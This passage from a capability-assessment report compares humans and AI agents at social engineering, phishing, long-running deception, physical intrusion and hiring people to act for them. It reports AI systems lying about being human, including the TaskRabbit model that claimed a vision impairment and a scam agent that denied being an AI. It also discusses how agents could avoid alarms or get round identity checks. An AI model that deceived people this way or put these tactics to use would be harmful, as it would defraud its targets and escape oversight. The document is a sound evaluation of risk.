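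An evaluator could separate the effects of stealth and speed by varying how soon defenders are allowed to respond. If people did better when defenders could act at once, but agents did better when defenders had to wait a day, agents would be relying on speed to make up for being easier to detect. The test would need several dozen attacks by each group. With only 20 each, a gap at least as large as 12 successes to six, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in nine if the groups were equally good.

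A developer could test whether agents can learn this knowledge by training one on practice networks, with penalties for raising alarms, then testing it on a network with monitoring software and defenders it had never encountered. If it raised far fewer alarms there than the same model without this training, the untrained model's extra alarms would have come from a lack of practice. If it had learned to avoid alarms only on the practice networks, experienced people would still know something the agent had not learned.

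## Access through people and buildings

An intruder who can't break into a firm's computers remotely may still get access through its staff or its building. At the accountancy firm, they might persuade the receptionist to share a password, or walk into the back office dressed as an electrician. The evidence differs for these two routes, which people who argue that humans remain ahead often mention together. In controlled tests of persuasion by text, AI systems have matched or beaten their human competitors. Nobody appears to have published a test in which people and agents tried to get into the same building.

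Most hacking tests, including AISI's ranges, leave out both routes, and the university penetration test by Lin and colleagues ruled out social engineering.

### Persuasion in text conversations

The largest comparison of AI and human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from AISI, the University of Oxford and two other universities. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant discussed a British policy question by text with a person or an AI system, without being told which. Participants rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with that of participants who had chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic.

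The human persuaders were experienced and had good reasons to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

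| Human persuaders | Points gained by the humans | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

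The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' pace and message length. The AI normally replied within a second and averaged 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the limit, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

Much social engineering takes place by phone, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second. An AI caller would therefore lose the speed advantage it had in the experiments, while a human caller could speak several times faster than the debaters wrote. The experiments included no speech, so they didn't measure the effect of a caller's tone or hesitation. But even an AI system that only matched elite debaters would be more persuasive than almost anyone a criminal could hire.

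The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. After a conversation with an AI system or a canvasser, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The ratio of more than three to one is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of 14.7 pence is much more certain.

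The format may have favored the AI. Participants and persuaders were strangers, and the human persuaders, unlike real fraudsters, couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

The experiments show that AI systems are very good at persuasion, but not that they can persuade people to ignore a restriction. Changing your view of a tax policy or giving a few pence to charity breaks no rule. A help-desk worker who resets a stranger's password may lose their job, and usually has a colleague to ask first. The stream of facts that changes someone's mind about a tax policy could also make that worker suspicious.

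Two findings would help both human and AI liars. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the partner's claims were false, and false claims were associated with changes of opinion about as strongly as true ones.

When the researchers contacted participants again months later, in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. This fading would hardly matter to a thief who needs one password right away, but a spy who needs an employee's help for a year would have to keep talking to them.

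### Phishing emails

Phishing means sending a deceptive message to make someone open a link or reveal a secret, and spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 people, most recruited around universities. Among those who received an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% when a person helped the system.

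The tie was notable at the time because studies from the year before had found that AI-written emails needed human help to match those of experts. However, each group had only about 25 people, so the result is compatible with a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction.

The human experts also wrote one email for their whole group of recipients, offering a research collaboration that would interest most students and academics, while the AI system searched the web for each recipient and wrote to them individually. An expert who spent a day on each recipient might have beaten the AI system, but few criminals could spend that long on each of thousands of targets. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large.

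The participants had agreed to receive marketing emails based on their background, so they probably clicked more readily than a bank's employees would. A click is also only the start of an intrusion, and no participant had to give up a password.

Writing to many people is most useful when nobody raises an alarm. Suppose 5% of a bank's employees would reveal a password in reply to an AI-written email. An agent that wrote to 60 of them would have a 95% chance of getting at least one password. Now suppose the agent writes to them one at a time, and each employee who isn't fooled has a 10% chance of reporting the email, which ends the attack. The agent's chance of success is then at most about 34%, however many employees the bank has. A person who spent a month preparing a single approach with a 40% chance of success would do better. The agent could improve its odds by writing to everyone at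 once, before the first report reaches the security team.

### Phone calls

Agents can also deceive people by voice. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes ViKing, which combines a language model with speech software and a telephone connection. In controlled experiments by Figueiredo and colleagues, ViKing persuaded people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates. A skilled human caller might have got more information from the same people, but no published trial appears to have compared the two.

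Agents have also handled ordinary business calls. Fortune (2026) reports that when a café run by Andon Labs needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers. This shows that an agent can keep a purposeful conversation going, but job applicants want to cooperate with the caller, whereas help-desk workers are supposed to be wary.

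In 2023, criminals broke into the American casino company MGM Resorts, reportedly after calling its IT help desk and deceiving the staff. Heiding and colleagues describe it as a 100-million-dollar breach. No AI agent is publicly known to have matched this kind of success against a large company. But nobody knows how many similar calls failed, at MGM or elsewhere, so the case doesn't provide a success rate to compare with an agent's.

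A company could compare professional testers and voice agents fairly by having both call its help desk over several months. The callers would need the same background information and goal, and the staff shouldn't know which calls were tests. The company should record how many calls succeeded and how many the staff reported, since one report could stop a real attacker from trying again.

### Deceptions that last for weeks

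An intruder who poses as a new supplier may have to exchange messages with a firm for a month, remember what they told each person, and answer an employee who asks why nobody has heard of them. A single email or phone call doesn't test whether the intruder can keep their story consistent.

The best evidence on longer deceptions comes from research into scams in which criminals befriend or court people online before persuading them to invest. In an experiment reported in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 volunteers texted with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its scaffold kept daily summaries, delayed its replies, added small typing mistakes and restarted conversations that had gone quiet.

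The volunteers trusted the agent more than the human partner (p < 0.01). On the last day, the agent persuaded 46% of volunteers to install a harmless app, while the human partners persuaded 18%.

The second result is less certain than the first because only ten people agreed to one request and four to the other. If the same four people agreed to both requests, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If nobody agreed to both, it would occur about 18% of the time. The agent also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, and some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity app.

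The human partners came from a university, had six hours of training and participated as part of their regular work. A professional fraudster has months of practice and far more to gain. The experiment suggests that an agent can beat a briefly trained person at building trust, but it can't show how an agent would compare with the best human fraudsters.

The agent made mistakes that might have led more suspicious people to realize it was an AI. It forgot one volunteer's name and introduced itself twice, but the volunteers accepted its apologies. Some asked whether it was an AI and believed its denial. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but it also suggests that people with a reason to look for signs of an AI could have noticed them. Firms might catch some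 AI callers by warning staff to expect them.

The criminals leave the final step to people. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia and found that many already used language models. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, and senior staff then took over to get the money. The experiment tested only the work of the 87%, so it is unknown whether an agent could replace the senior staff.

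A persuasive conversation may not help if the other person decides to check. An employee can phone a supplier on a number already on file, look up a name in the staff directory or ask to see a passport. In July 2026, a human reviewer rejected an agent's malicious contribution to a public software project, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

Both agents and people can create online profiles that support a false story. A human spy can also take a real job at the target firm under their own name, which is much harder to detect. The spy would pass every identity check honestly, and after a year would have colleagues willing to vouch for them. No experiment has compared people and agents at anything like this. If humans still have an advantage in social engineering, it is more likely to be in such long deceptions than in writing a convincing message.

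### What building testers do

Some penetration testers specialise in buildings. With the owner's written permission, they try to reach a particular room or object and then report which locks, alarms, guards and procedures failed to stop them. They usually begin by researching the building and the people who use it. On the day, they watch who comes and goes, choose a moment, and change the plan if a guard is standing somewhere unexpected.

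Much of this is planning, and there is no obvious reason why an agent should be bad at it. An agent can read public documents about a building, compare possible routes and invent a plausible reason for a visit. At the accountancy firm, it might correctly conclude that the back office is empty at lunchtime, but it can't walk in because it has no body.

Someone standing in reception can also see that a door doesn't close properly or that the guard knows every employee by sight. An agent would need cameras or a human helper to learn this. It could work around its lack of a body by controlling equipment in the building, using people, or operating a robot.

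### Equipment in the building

Many buildings have locks, cameras and lifts that staff can control over a network. An agent can attack these with the skills it already has. For example, an agent worked its way from office computers to machinery on AISI's Cooling Tower range, although the range was undefended and did not include door locks.

Unlocking a door remotely only helps if someone is there to go through it. An agent that unlocked the back office at the accountancy firm could not carry away the payroll server. It could see the server through the building's cameras, or perhaps damage it by switching off the cooling, so controlling a building's equipment is a better substitute for physical presence in spying or sabotage than in theft. It is no substitute where the owner relies on an ordinary key and a guard.

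### Hired and deceived people

*The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals (now called METR), describes an early test of whether a model could get help from a person, run before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers gave the model $250 and an account on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked it to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out of a website. The model hired a worker, who opened an account for it with a CAPTCHA-solving service and then solved puzzles from screenshots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

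The test became well known for that lie, which the model came up with by itself. But the idea of hiring someone came from the researchers' instructions, and one of the researchers did the model's typing and clicking. When the model got stuck at the login page, that researcher suggested going back to the worker. The last CAPTCHA then expired before the model could submit the answer, so it never got in. The test shows that a model could persuade an unsuspecting person to help with a small online task, but not that it could arrange that help by itself.

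Hiring people has since become much easier for agents. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets software advertise jobs, choose workers and pay them. On its page *Hire humans for any task*, RentAHuman claims to have more than 787,000 profiles listing over 100 countries. An agent would evidently not be held back by a shortage of willing people.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 jobs on public display two weeks after the launch. The jobs had 12,049 openings for workers, and hardly any had been filled. The study puts the share filled at 0.8% in one passage, but its figures in another work out at 2.4%. A third of the jobs had come through channels meant for software, often in bursts too fast for someone typing, although people can use those channels too. Only 14 jobs required the worker to be at a particular location.

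Some of the jobs were clearly meant to get around restrictions. Eight were for bulk accounts or verified financial accounts, and one was for help with one-time login codes. Four involved posing as someone else, including in job interviews and daily meetings, at a median of 60 dollars an hour. An agent that can't pass an identity check in person could in principle hire someone who can. But Mehta and Deshkumar attribute the identity jobs they describe to human operators, and found no proof that any agent had posted a job without a person behind it.

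*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of what agents can do outside the laboratory, cautions that researchers need to repeat the study at other times and on other platforms before drawing general conclusions. It also notes that a platform would have to look at combinations of jobs to detect abuse, because each job may look harmless alone. For example, one worker might photograph a building and another deliver a parcel to it, without either knowing about the other.

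Reports of successful hires mostly concern simple errands. According to Semafor, an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. Futurism's *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?* describes an agent that hired a man in Mexico to release a lobster into the sea. The man complained publicly that he hadn't received his money. The agent couldn't view photographs or video, so its human handlers had to tell it whether he had done the job. An agent that could view them would still have depended on what the worker chose to film.

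Andon Labs provides better evidence that an agent can manage people over a longer period. Its agent Luna hired two full-time workers for a shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that in the first two weeks Luna made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person who can hire anyone. An agent recruiting people for a burglary would have no respectable company to employ them or guarantee their pay, and it would have to hide its purpose or find a willing criminal.

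*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires people gains all the physical capabilities of a human actor. This goes too far, because someone who can walk and drive may not stay calm when a guard asks a question. A hired person who doesn't know the real purpose can't adapt the plan when something goes wrong, but one who knows it can refuse, demand more money or call the police.

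Splitting the work among several people also adds risk. If a plan needs five errands and each worker has an 80% chance of doing theirs properly, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. The agent could replace a worker who didn't turn up, but it couldn't undo a report from one who became suspicious. A professional who enters the building alone avoids most of these risks.

Agents can narrow the human advantage by hiring strangers, but this gives them no advantage of their own, because human criminals can hire strangers too. A person who plans a break-in can also choose to carry it out themselves, which an agent can't do.

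### Robots

An agent could use a robot, which wouldn't ask questions or talk to the police as a human helper might. But the robot would have to reach the building, get through doors made for people, and avoid attracting attention in a place where a stranger with a clipboard might pass unnoticed. No published trial appears to have tested a robot controlled by an AI agent against a guarded building, so the size of the human advantage is a matter of judgement. A robot that already works in the building, such as a cleaning machine, is a more plausible helper, but the agent would first have to take control of it, as with any other equipment on the network.

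Even a robot that is bad at breaking in could be useful if the attacker risked little when it failed. A caught burglar may go to prison, whereas the owner of a captured robot loses the machine and possibly leaves some evidence behind. As with failed logins, this would favour the agent only if the guards didn't become more alert after the first attempt.

To compare how well people and agents get into buildings, an owner would have to let both try. The agent could have a budget for hiring helpers, if the helpers had agreed to be part of a test and the guards knew how to confirm the owner's permission. The owner should also repeat the test with a person directing the same helpers. If the helpers did equally well both times, that would suggest the agent plans as well as the person, and any advantage professional testers still had would come from being there themselves.

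### How much a body matters

One objection is that a thief seldom needs to enter a building. A bank's money and customer records are on computers that staff and customers use remotely, as are most companies' emails and designs. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 and the attacks that Google described a year later took place over computer networks. An intruder who can work from another country has little reason to risk arrest by going in person. AI agents' inability to enter a building therefore protects only the systems that can't be reached online.

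The systems that can't be reached over a network may be the most important. Owners who understand the danger keep some things off outside networks, such as military secrets, the controls of dangerous machinery, or the backup copies a bank would need after an attack. An agent that can break into every online system still can't reach these unless somebody carries something in or out. Counting how many systems require physical access therefore understates how much having a body helps a spy or saboteur, though it describes an ordinary thief's position fairly well.

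Humans almost certainly have an advantage in physical access, since agents have no bodies, but very few people can use it to reach the best-protected targets, such as isolated computers. Those who can are mostly employees, visitors with a good reason to be there, and professional spies. Once they reach an isolated computer, they may want an agent's help with whatever is on it.

Better agents could make this human advantage more valuable. If a bank no longer trusts its online defenses, it can move its backups offline or require two managers to approve large payments in the same room. An attacker would then need to be there in person or persuade someone who is. The bank can't protect everything this way, because customers expect to pay bills without visiting a branch.
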